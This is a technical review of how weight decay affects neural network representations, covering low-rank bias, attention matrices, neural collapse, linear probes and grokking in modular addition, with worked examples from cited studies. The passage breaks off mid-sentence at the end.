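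Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *Linear Neural Network Layers Promote Learning Single- and Multiple-Index Models*, isolated the effect of multiplying weight matrices by adding linear layers before a single ReLU layer. The extra layers don't change which functions the network can compute, so they affect which function is preferred only through the weight decay penalty. They proved that the functions that fit the data with the smallest penalty are nearly constant except along a few input directions. In an example with two inputs where the true function varied along only one direction, a two-layer network failed to learn this structure, while a four-layer network came close to it.

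Weight decay may need those extra layers to have much effect. In *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on five-dimensional noise placed in 20 dimensions. With weight decay alone, the compressed representation used every dimension, just as it did with no regularization. With the linear layers alone, its singular values dropped sharply after the fifth. With both, the remaining values fell to around 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error.

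A more general result comes from Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, whose paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026. They consider any stationary point of the penalized loss, a place where its gradient is zero, even if the network still makes many mistakes there. For linear networks with one output, every weight matrix before the last layer has rank 1. For a class of nonlinear networks, they give a lower bound on the ratio ‖W‖₂/‖W‖, where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value. The ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank 1 and lower when many directions share the weight. Averaged over the L layers, it is at least

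√(λ / loss^(1/2 − 1/L))

The bound rises with λ, but it is weak at ordinary settings. With three layers, λ = 0.0001 and a training loss of 0.1, it guarantees an average ratio of only about 0.012, while the ratio for a 100 × 100 matrix is always at least 0.1. Their experiment is better evidence. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 10 units on labels that were hard to fit, and the average ratio rose with λ even when the networks misclassified many examples.

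Weight decay is not the only route to low rank. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, favours functions with a small representation cost even without weight decay. In a four-class example, Jacot found that adding the L2 penalty made little difference to the boundaries between classes, but adding layers clearly changed them.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain products of exactly the right kind. An attention head decides how much the token with activation x should draw on the token with activation y, using a score based on

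yᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q x

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. It then passes y through a value matrix W_V and a projection matrix P, and adds the result to the activation of the first token. Nothing nonlinear stands between W_K and W_Q, or between P and W_V, so weight decay on the four matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the two products.

In 2024, Kobayashi and colleagues found the predicted effect in several small models. They measured each matrix's pseudo-rank, which is the fraction of its singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. In a language model with 125 million parameters and the standard GPT-3 settings, the pseudo-rank of both products fell as λ rose. The usual λ = 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer showed the same pattern.

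Weight decay on the attention layers had little effect on performance. With λ = 0.1 in the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 with no decay on attention, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25. Decay on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 with attention decay held at 0.1.

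They also examined Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The query and key matrices were close to balanced, as were the value and projection matrices, and the squared-norm penalty nearly matched the nuclear norm. This is good evidence that the penalty takes the predicted form on a real model, but it doesn't show how many directions it removed.

In larger and more recent experiments, the usual setting removed very few. Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters at different values of λ and used the same pseudo-rank:

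| Weight decay | Query-key product | Value-projection product |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | nearly full rank | nearly full rank |
| λ = 1.0 | roughly half | still close to full rank |

"Full" rank here means the highest rank that one head allows, which is far below the width of the activations. OLMo-2's activations have 2,048 dimensions, but each of its 16 heads has only 128, so a head's product can't exceed rank 128. In the Llama-2 models they trained, the rank of the value projection hardly changed for λ up to 1.0, but at higher values both the rank and the model's performance collapsed.

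The identity applies equally to both products, so it can't explain why they respond differently. Presumably most value-projection directions reduce the loss by more than they add to the weight-decay penalty, while many query-key directions don't. The training schedule may matter too. When Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on seven times as much data, attention ranks were lower at λ = 0.1, but the fully trained public OLMo-2 model, which was trained on far more data still, was nearly full rank. They suspect that the difference comes from how the learning rate changed during training.

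Other measures can make the same matrices look low-rank. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori report that the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J have stable ranks far below the size of their matrices. They define stable rank as a matrix's Frobenius norm divided by its largest singular value, though many researchers square this ratio. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of only 1.4, because one direction is much stronger than the rest, but its pseudo-rank is 0.95, because the other 99 singular values make up most of the sum. A low stable rank is therefore compatible with the nearly full ranks that Han and colleagues found. Attributing the low stable ranks of Phi-2 and GPT-J to weight decay would also require comparison models trained at a different λ.

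### Does low rank make latents linear?

In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, networks trained with weight decay had low rank. With λ = 1 and 1,024 features, two principal components accounted for 99.57% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the random network, and these components were linear in the two latents. But a probe also read the latents perfectly without weight decay, so low rank wasn't necessary for reading them.

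Low rank is also not sufficient for a latent to be linearly readable, because rank limits how many directions the features can use but not how the latent varies along them. For example, an angle θ can be stored as a circle, with the features cos θ and sin θ. These features have rank 2 and determine θ completely. But if θ is spread evenly from −π to π, the best linear probe for it is 2 sin θ, since the cosine doesn't help, and its forward R² is only 6/π², or about 0.61. The probe gives nearly the same estimate for angles of 3 and 0.14 radians, because their sines are nearly equal.

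Higher rank would make θ easier to read with this probe. If the network also had the features sin 2θ, sin 3θ and so on up to sin 10θ, forward R² would rise to 0.94.

Stronger compression wouldn't straighten the circle either. Jacot uses the circle to show how the two kinds of rank can differ. A point on it can move only along the curve, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But every continuous map from the circle to a line sends some different points to the same place, so the bottleneck rank is 2. Zeng and colleagues saw this when they trained their autoencoder, with weight decay and linear layers, on a simulated spiral wave that repeats over time. One number, the phase of the cycle, describes the wave's state, but the autoencoder kept two dimensions out of ten.

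A network can also represent a non-circular latent nonlinearly. Suppose z is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the network's only feature is z³. The rank is 1 and the feature determines z, but forward R² is only 0.84. Jacot trained a 25-layer network with an L2 penalty on a problem whose answer depends almost entirely on two summary numbers. The network learned a two-dimensional representation related to those numbers by a one-to-one transformation, which need not be linear.

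In language models, the rank of a weight matrix can also differ from the rank of the activations. The query-key product only determines which tokens a head attends to and writes nothing into the activations, so halving its rank doesn't halve the number of directions available to a probe. Han and colleagues found that linear probes generally worked better on models trained with more weight decay, but the attention ranks and the representations changed together, so the experiment can't show that lower rank was the cause.

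Low rank reliably makes directions compete. According to Jacot and colleagues, the best hidden layers under an L2 penalty keep only the information about the input that the next layer needs. Which latents survive, and in what form, therefore depends on what the network has to output. In the simulation, the outputs were the two latents themselves, read by a linear map, so the directions worth keeping despite the penalty were already linear in the latents.

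## Does weight decay make latents decodable, or make them dominate the features?

In a network's last layer, weight decay mainly makes the target latents dominate the features. If the network's output is accurate, these latents are linearly decodable there even without weight decay, because the output is a linear map of the features. But accurate output doesn't determine what else the features contain, and weight decay affects that.

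### A model with free features

*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact effect of weight decay in a simplified network called the unconstrained feature model. In this model, the last-layer features can take any values, as if the earlier layers could produce any output.

Take M training examples with n targets each, and let the columns of a matrix Y hold the targets. The columns of H hold the d features of each example, W is the n × d readout matrix, and b is a constant for each target. Training chooses W, H and b to minimize

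‖WH + b − Y‖² / (2M) + (λ_H / 2M) · ‖H‖² + (λ_W / 2) · ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. Minimizing it would be ordinary linear regression if H were fixed, but here the inputs to the regression are adjustable too. The other two terms stand in for weight decay. Real weight decay acts on the weights that produce the features, not the features themselves, so the penalty on H roughly substitutes for decay in all the earlier layers.

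### No penalty: decodable, with room for anything else

When both penalties are zero, Andriopoulos and colleagues proved that the perfect solutions are exactly those in which W has rank n and

H = W⁺Y + (I − W⁺W)Z

We don't need b here. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, turns each list of targets into the shortest feature vector that W maps back to it. Z can be any matrix, but the factor I − W⁺W keeps only the part of Z that lies in directions to which W gives no weight. This part of the features, which we call the unused part, has no effect on the output.

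Multiplying by W confirms this. WW⁺ is the identity and W(I − W⁺W) is zero, so WH = Y for any Z. The targets are perfectly decodable in every solution, but the unused part can be any size.

Suppose one feature equals a target with variance 1, and 511 unused features vary independently of it. Reverse R² is 0.16 if each unused feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.002 if each has a standard deviation of 1. Forward R² is 1 in both cases.

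### With a penalty: nothing but the targets

The unused part adds to ‖H‖² without reducing the prediction error. With any positive λ_H, the best size for it is therefore zero.

The full solution depends on the covariance matrix of the targets, Σ, and on the product of the two penalties, c = λ_W · λ_H. If c is smaller than every eigenvalue of Σ (for uncorrelated targets, this means smaller than the variance of each one), all the best solutions have

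H = √(λ_W / λ_H) · Wᵀ Σ^(−1/2) (Y − Ȳ)

where Ȳ holds the average of each target. Everything in front of Y − Ȳ is one fixed matrix, so the features are a linear image of the centred targets. Forward R² and reverse R² are both 1. This is an exact linear world model, at least if the targets are the only latents on the researcher's list.

With a single target of variance 1, we can derive the solution in a few lines. Let the features be a · (y − ȳ) along some direction, and let the readout have weight w along the same direction. The network then predicts p · (y − ȳ) plus the average, where p = aw, and the loss is

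(1 − p)²/2 + (λ_H · a² + λ_W · w²)/2

For a fixed p, the smallest possible penalty on a and w is √c · p, by the same inequality that gives the nuclear norm. Minimizing (1 − p)²/2 + √c · p over p then gives p = 1 − √c, which is soft-thresholding again.

If both penalties are 0.01, then √c = 0.01 and p = 0.99. Equal penalties make a and w equal, so the squared norm of the readout is also 0.99. The predictions shrink by 1% towards the average, which gives the network's own output an R² of 0.9999. A probe fitted afterwards without a penalty can undo the shrinkage, so forward R² is exactly 1, as it was with no penalty.

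In this model, weight decay can reduce decodability but can't improve it. For example, if two uncorrelated targets have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 and both penalties are 0.3, then √c is 0.3, which is larger than the weaker target's standard deviation. Fitting the weaker target would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The best solution therefore predicts that target's average for every input and leaves it out of the features, so no probe could recover it.

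### Why it is costly to store a latent in a small feature

Kutluozen and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay through the readout: a small feature needs large readout weights, which the penalty discourages.

The one-target example shows how strong this pressure is. If the feature has a tenth of the target's spread (a = 0.1), an accurate readout needs a weight w of about 10, and the two penalties add up to about 0.5. If the feature has the same spread as the target (a = 1), the readout needs a weight of only 1, and the penalties add up to 0.01.

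But the readout penalty only favors a larger latent part and doesn't directly affect the unused part. The penalty on the features removes the unused part. Without it, this model would have no best solution, because the unpenalized features could grow forever while the readout weights shrank. Andriopoulos and colleagues checked the trade-off in trained networks by fixing λ_W at 0.01 and raising λ_H. The features shrank and the readout weights grew, as the formulas predict.

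### How much weight decay does it take?

In theory, any positive amount of weight decay is enough to remove the unused part of the features. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) proved that the best features approach W⁺Y, with no unused part, as both penalties shrink towards zero and their ratio approaches a positive constant. With no penalty, every possible unused part is equally good, so the set of best features changes abruptly between no penalty and a tiny one.

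Once the readout has settled, gradient descent in this model shrinks the unused part only through the penalty, so halving λ doubles the time this takes. In a training run of limited length, a tiny λ might therefore look the same as no penalty.

Andriopoulos and colleagues tested the predictions on six datasets:

| Dataset | Input | Targets | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | state of a simulated robot | 2 joint torques | 1,000 |
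| Reacher | state of a simulated robot arm | 2 joint torques | 1,000 |
| Hopper | state of a simulated one-legged robot | 3 joint torques | 10,000 |
| CARLA 1D | image from a simulated car | speed | 600,000 |
| CARLA 2D | image from a simulated car | speed and steering angle | 600,000 |
| UTKFace | photograph of a face | age | 25,000 |

They used small fully connected networks for the robots and ResNets for the images. To measure the unused part of the features, they scaled each feature vector to length 1 and took the squared length of the part outside the directions the readout uses. They also measured how much lay outside the n largest principal components, and compared the angles and sizes of the readout weights with the theory.

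With weight decay, both remainders fell close to zero on all six datasets. The paper calls this neural regression collapse, since researchers had previously studied neural collapse only in classification. It doesn't report reverse R², but if the unused part is zero, subtracting the constant from the network's output and multiplying by W⁺ gives the features. If the network also fits its targets, its features are therefore nearly a linear function of those targets, at least on the training data.

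They report no collapse with λ = 0, but a small increase in λ was enough to produce it. Their measures also fell somewhat without weight decay, which they attribute to a tendency of gradient descent to find solutions with small weights. The runs were also very long, at 200,000 to 1.5 million passes through the data for the robots. On Hopper, the learning rate and λ were both 0.01, so a weight with no gradient would halve about every 7,000 steps.

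The free-feature assumption is unrealistic, but its detailed predictions hold up surprisingly well. It implies that the prediction errors for different targets should be uncorrelated and have the same variance, c. In a network trained on Reacher, a plot of one error against the other looked like a round, featureless cloud, as predicted. When the free-feature model's penalties on features and readout replaced weight decay, collapse again depended on their strength.

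Dong and colleagues extended the robot experiments to as many as eight targets. The features collapsed more as λ increased, so the effect looks more gradual than abrupt. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, and extra layers could also cause collapse with little or no weight decay. The collapsed networks made worse predictions on new data, so using weight decay to cause collapse is not always desirable.

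### Two latents in a simulation

The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues is the most direct test, because it measures forward and reverse R² in networks that differ only in weight decay. It works as follows:

1. Draw two latents, z₁ and z₂, evenly from −1 to 1.
2. Turn them into 256 inputs of the form cos(ω · z + φ), each with its own random frequencies ω and phase φ, which never change. The network sees only these inputs. A linear map of the latents explains about 25% of their variance.
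3. Pass the inputs through a ReLU layer and then a linear layer, which gives the features f(x). Both layers have the same width, from 4 to 1,024 units.
4. Train the network and a linear readout together to output z₁ and z₂, using AdamW on 8,000 examples, with λ = 0 or λ = 1 on all weights.
5. Freeze the network and fit new probes in both directions.

The table gives the results at width 1,024, with an untrained network for comparison. The last column comes from a rerun of the simulation, in which the probe was fitted on latents within 0.8 of the centre and tested on those farther out.

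| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Forward R², outer latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 1.000 | 0.784 | 0.996 |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Weight decay made no difference to ordinary decoding, but it raised the latents' share of the variance from 78% to 99%. Without weight decay, the share dipped to about 70% at intermediate widths, whereas with λ = 1 the share stayed near 100% at every width.

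Training on the task contributed more than weight decay, though. It raised reverse R² from about 0.2 to 0.78, and weight decay added the remaining 0.21. In the rerun, the two largest principal components of the network without weight decay held 79.7% of the variance, which is the ceiling on reverse R². The measured value was 0.786, or 99% of that ceiling, so these two components were already almost perfectly linear in the latents. The other 20% of the variance lay in smaller components, and nearly all of it was gone with λ = 1.

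The network was still nonlinear despite the linear result. With λ = 1, the 2,000 test points activated about 1,988 different combinations of ReLU units, so the network applied a different linear formula to nearly every point. Together, these formulas undid the cosines and laid the latents out on a flat plane.

It is less clear which part of weight decay was responsible. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the gain to the penalty on the readout, but they applied decay to every weight. Decay also removes what remains of the random starting weights, and many of those in the last feature layer contribute to feature directions that the readout doesn't use. This removal is less clean under AdamW than under plain gradient descent, but it could still account for much of the gain. A run with decay on the readout alone would separate the two explanations.

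The simulation has two other limitations. First, it tests only two values of λ, and λ = 1 is ten times the usual setting for language models. With λ = 0.1 and the same schedule, a weight with no gradient would keep 67% of its starting size, so the unused part would probably shrink much less. Second, the untrained network already had a forward R² of 1.000, which weight decay could not improve, so the simulation doesn't test whether weight decay helps when a latent is hard to decode.

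### Neural collapse in classification

Classification has a similar result, with a proof that doesn't treat the features as free variables. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of all the training examples in a class converge to a single point late in training. The points for different classes spread out evenly, and the readout weights for each class line up with its point.

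The targets in this case are the class labels, each written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If all inputs in a class have the same feature vector, the features are a linear function of these lists, so the labels explain all of the features' variance.

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, consider networks that end in at least two linear layers. Let V be the matrix that produces the last features H, and W the readout that follows it. The core of the proof has three steps:

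1. The network fits the training data, so WH ≈ Y. All examples of a class have nearly the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that W doesn't use.
2. Weight decay balances the two matrices until WᵀW ≈ VVᵀ. The directions into which V writes are then the same ones that W reads, so V can't put anything into the unused directions.
3. Hence H ≈ W⁺Y, which has one feature vector for each class.

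The last formula is the free-feature model's formula with the unused part removed, but here it comes from gradient descent on the actual weights.

In the first phase of the proof, the network fits the data, which takes time proportional to log(1/λ). In the second phase, the matrices become balanced, which takes time proportional to 1/λ. For λ = 0.001, log(1/λ) is about 7 and 1/λ is 1,000. The constants of proportionality could change this comparison a lot, but for a small enough λ, the classes become decodable well before they dominate the features.

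The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for the image collection CIFAR-10), and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. The nonlinear function must be smooth with a slope that never reaches zero, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. The starting weights must also satisfy a special condition. To show that the classes spread out evenly, Jacot and colleagues need a further assumption, such as a solution close to the best possible one. They also found clear collapse in ordinary ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. These experiments support the theory, but they all used weight decay, so they don't show what happens when λ is zero.

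Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, did make that comparison, in about 3,900 training runs on small image datasets. No optimizer produced strong collapse without weight decay. This may be partly because most runs lasted only 200 passes through the data. The paper cites earlier theoretical work in which a simplified model collapses without any decay. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* also connects the strength of collapse to λ. For networks close to the lowest possible loss, it gives a bound that depends only on λ, the training loss and whether the last layer uses batch normalization, which rescales activations during training.

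The form of weight decay also mattered. Networks trained with SGD, or with Adam and an L2 penalty, could collapse fully, but those trained with AdamW could not. This failure was more in the readout than in the features, so it is weaker evidence against the theory for language models, which usually use AdamW. Zhao and colleagues measured the spread of features within a class relative to the spread between classes. In a typical comparison, this ratio was 0.04 for Adam and 0.20 for AdamW, and both had fallen by more than 97% since the start of training. In the runs they selected for the best alignment between readout and features, it was 0.04 for Adam and 0.01 for AdamW.

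AdamW didn't align the readout weights with the class points. In classification, the gradients for the different classes' readout weights add up to zero. AdamW rescales each of them separately, so they no longer add up to zero, and the weights can drift together in a direction that doesn't affect the predictions. Zhao and colleagues proved this only for a simplified optimizer that uses the sign of each gradient. AdamW still seems to make the target dominate the features about as well as the other optimizers do, which agrees with the simulation of the two latents.

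### Middle layers, untaught latents and new inputs

These theorems all concern the last layer or the last few linear layers. Many probes read from middle layers, which have nonlinear functions after them, so the readout argument doesn't apply directly. In the experiments by Jacot and colleagues, the nonlinear layers stayed much less balanced than the linear ones. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports collapse in earlier layers for regression, in several architectures. It compares ResNets trained on CARLA 2D with λ = 0.005, 0.0005, 0.00005 and 0, and concludes that weight decay is necessary for the features in these layers to align with the weights applied to them. This extends the pattern to middle layers, but still only for targets.

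The free-feature model predicts that untaught latents disappear, because its best features depend only on the targets. If a driving network outputs speed and steering angle, its fully collapsed last layer has only two dimensions, which encode those two outputs. A probe there couldn't find the colour of the car ahead unless colour was correlated with speed or steering. Real networks rarely collapse so completely, and colour might still be readable in an earlier layer. But the model doesn't explain why an untaught latent could be read linearly from any layer, as animal positions can in DINOv3 and the board can in OthelloGPT.

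Even for targets, the theorems describe only the features of the training examples, while researchers score a probe on other data. The free-feature model never uses the inputs, so it would predict exactly the same collapse if someone shuffled the ages among the photographs in UTKFace. A large enough network could memorize the shuffled ages, and its features on the training photographs would then lie on a line ordered by the wrong ages. On new photographs, a probe would find nothing useful. Whether a target is decodable from new data depends on whether the network has learned a general rule or memorized the training targets.

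## Why does weight decay favour generalizing circuits over memorizing ones?

Weight decay favours a generalizing circuit when that circuit needs less weight than a memorizing one to give the same training answers with the same confidence. A memorizing circuit stores answers one by one, so it needs more weight as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit computes the answers by a rule that takes the same weight however many examples there are, so with enough data it needs less weight than the memorizing circuit. Its features also work on new inputs, which a probe should be tested on.

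Most of the evidence comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers can work out exactly what those networks compute.

### Grokking on modular addition

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables. A network groks when it starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. Hours on a 12-hour clock add this way with P = 12, so 9 + 5 = 2.

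In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. They used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, so a weight with no gradient shrank to 37% of its size every 1,000 steps. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the test pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

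### The circuit, worked for a small modulus

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the final network and found that it adds numbers by rotating around circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P. The network then does three things:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). This places the numbers around a circle, and k sets how many times they wind around it.
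2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is a weighted sum of the values from step 2, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c.

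The result of step 3 is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. Adding up the results for several frequencies gives each answer's logit, the score the network assigns to it.

Take P = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so the correct answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 72°, which puts a at 216° and b at 288°. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which is the point at 144°, or two units. The scores are:

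| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.69 less than the correct one. With two, every wrong answer scores 2.5 less, because only the correct answer scores high on both frequencies. Extra frequencies matter more for larger P. With P = 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

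The evidence for this circuit is strong. The map from the feed-forward neurons to the logits had approximately rank 10, with a cosine and a sine direction for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the activations along those ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss from giving every answer the same probability.

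### What becomes linearly decodable

A linear probe can read the cosines and sines, but mostly not the numbers themselves. The cosine or sine of the sum explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along each of the ten directions. Those directions came from the network's output weights, so a probe fitted to read the cosines and sines should do at least as well.

A probe that predicts the answer as an ordinary number from 0 to 112, using only these ten cosines and sines, would have a forward R² of about 0.006. Even the lowest of the five frequencies winds the numbers around its circle 14 times, so neighbours on the circle are far apart as numbers. If a network used k = 1, forward R² would be at least 0.61, the value for the angle stored as a circle. The frequencies vary between training runs, so two networks that use the same method could get very different scores from a probe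 for the number.

A linear probe could read any function of the input a from a random embedding, because the embedding has 128 dimensions for only 113 numbers. After training, only six frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding. Generalization has therefore made the original number harder to read linearly than it was from a random embedding, unless the other frequencies remain in tiny amounts that a probe can amplify.

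### Two progress measures

Test accuracy jumps suddenly, but the circuit forms gradually. Nanda and colleagues showed this with two measurements that they could take at any point in training:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits. It falls when the generalizing circuit starts to work.
- Excluded loss removes those five frequencies and tests what remains on the training data. It stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

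In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized, and excluded loss fell while restricted loss stayed high. From then until about pass 9,400, the network switched methods. Restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, although training and test loss hardly moved. Test loss dropped only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the rest of the memorizing circuit disappeared.

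The sum of squared weights fell during the switch and dropped sharply in the last phase, which suggests that weight decay drove both. Smaller values of the weight decay coefficient λ also delayed grokking considerably. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), weight decay likewise prunes the frequencies that the final circuit doesn't use.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay would favour one circuit over another when both already fit the data. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Larger logits for the correct answers lower the training loss, so gradient descent pushes them higher, while weight decay counters this by shrinking the weights. A more efficient circuit lowers the loss more for the same weight penalty, so it ends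 up stronger.

Their theory needs three ingredients to produce grokking:

- The network has a generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit, and both fit the training data.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
- The generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

A simple model shows how the competition works. In a network of κ layers without added constants, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s^κ. If a circuit needs a weight norm of Q to produce a logit of 1, it therefore needs Q · o^(1/κ) for a logit of o. Let the generalizing circuit contribute a logit of g and the memorizing circuit a logit of m. On the training data both are correct, so the training loss depends only on g + m. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to

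λ · (Q_gen² · g^(2/κ) + Q_mem² · m^(2/κ))

and the best solution splits the total logit as cheaply as possible. When κ is 2 or more, the efficient circuit takes everything. This is the same effect that removes weak directions from a product of two matrices. When κ is below 2, both circuits survive in unequal amounts. With κ = 1.2 and Q_mem twice Q_gen, g is eight times m.

Varma and colleagues simulated this case using lookup tables in place of real circuits. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one, reproducing the usual grokking curve. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, it never grew. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell at the same time as training loss. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but it assumes that the generalizing circuit is more efficient.

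### Why memorizing costs more as the data grow

The argument that generalizing circuits need less weight than memorizing ones rests on what happens when an example is added to the training set. A generalizing circuit already predicts any new example correctly, so it doesn't have to change and its efficiency stays the same. A memorizing circuit nearly always gets the new example wrong and needs extra weight to fix the error, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows.

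To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. To get memorization, they gave every training pair a random answer, so there was no rule to learn. To get generalization, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the trigonometric circuit supplied over 95% of the logits' norm. Among networks with equally large logits, the weight norm of memorizing networks increased with the size of the training set, while that of generalizing networks stayed the same.

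However, efficiency varied a lot between networks, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights lead to different versions of each circuit, such as versions that use different sets of frequencies, and that these versions differ in efficiency.

### A critical dataset size that doesn't depend on λ

For a handful of examples, memorizing presumably requires a smaller weight norm than learning a rule. At some dataset size between a handful and the full table, the two must require the same norm. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size.

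Under their theory, changing λ doesn't move it. In the formula above, λ multiplies the penalties on both circuits, so it cancels out of the comparison. Doubling λ doubles both penalties and leads to smaller logits, but the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. The theory requires some weight decay, and the strength of that weight decay affects how long the network takes to generalize. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found that the time to generalization was inversely proportional to λ times the learning rate, until λ became too large.

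The cancellation relies on both circuits scaling the same way. If the memorizing circuit used effectively fewer layers than the generalizing one, its weight decay penalty would grow faster with logit size. The critical size would then depend on logit size, and therefore on λ.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical size to predict an effect that nobody had tested for, which they call ungrokking. If a network that has already learned the rule is trained further on a dataset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing, because the memorizing circuit now needs a smaller weight norm than the generalizing one to produce the same logits.

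The networks first trained on all 12,769 pairs until test accuracy reached 100%. They then continued training on subsets, including seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs with ten random seeds each. On small enough subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The subsets contained no new examples, so new material wasn't overwriting what the networks had learned. The curves of final test accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly across different values of λ.

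The best evidence for the theory is that the threshold is sharp and doesn't depend on λ, which we wouldn't expect if networks just had a general tendency to forget. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, and for most of them the threshold didn't depend on λ either.

Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might survive. Test accuracy would then rise late but stop partway, which is called semi-grokking. This was hard to produce. Of 200 networks trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that finished with 83% test accuracy. Others only paused partway. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the data, then rose to 100%. The paper acknowledges that longer training might also have brought many of the semi-grokked networks to full accuracy.

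There may also be no single critical dataset size. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended at a test accuracy of around 70%, but networks that had already learned the rule kept 70% with 800–1,000 pairs. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the circuits' relative weight-decay penalties, probably because the starting point affects which versions of the circuits gradient descent can find.

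The theory also doesn't explain why some networks grok without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports such cases in which the weight norm grew during grokking. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits.

### When λ decides what a network keeps

The cancellation applies only when two circuits give the same training answers. When only memorization can produce an answer, the network must either incur the weight penalty for memorizing it or get it wrong.

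Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, created this situation by giving random answers to 10% of the training pairs. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition at four values of λ:

| λ | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | failed |
| 0.0001 | learned | learned | learned |
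| 0.0005 | learned | not learned | learned |
| 0.001 | training didn't converge | training didn't converge | training didn't converge |

With weight decay at λ = 0.0001, the network had one circuit that applied a rule to the clean pairs and another that stored memorized answers for the exceptions, which no rule could cover. At λ = 0.0005, it had only the rule circuit.

Their analysis also suggests why a strong enough λ stops everything. Each neuron has a strength for each of its two inputs and one for its output. When the starting weights are small, each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it at the rate λ. If all three equal u, then

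du/dt = C · u² − λ · u

where C depends on the data. A neuron grows only if u starts above λ/C, and otherwise it fades away. Random answers lower C, because they don't push the neuron in a consistent direction. In the experiment, most neurons did shrink towards zero. The few that grew settled on mostly one frequency, and nearly all of the push came from correctly labelled pairs.

Other experiments agree that the useful range of λ has an upper end:

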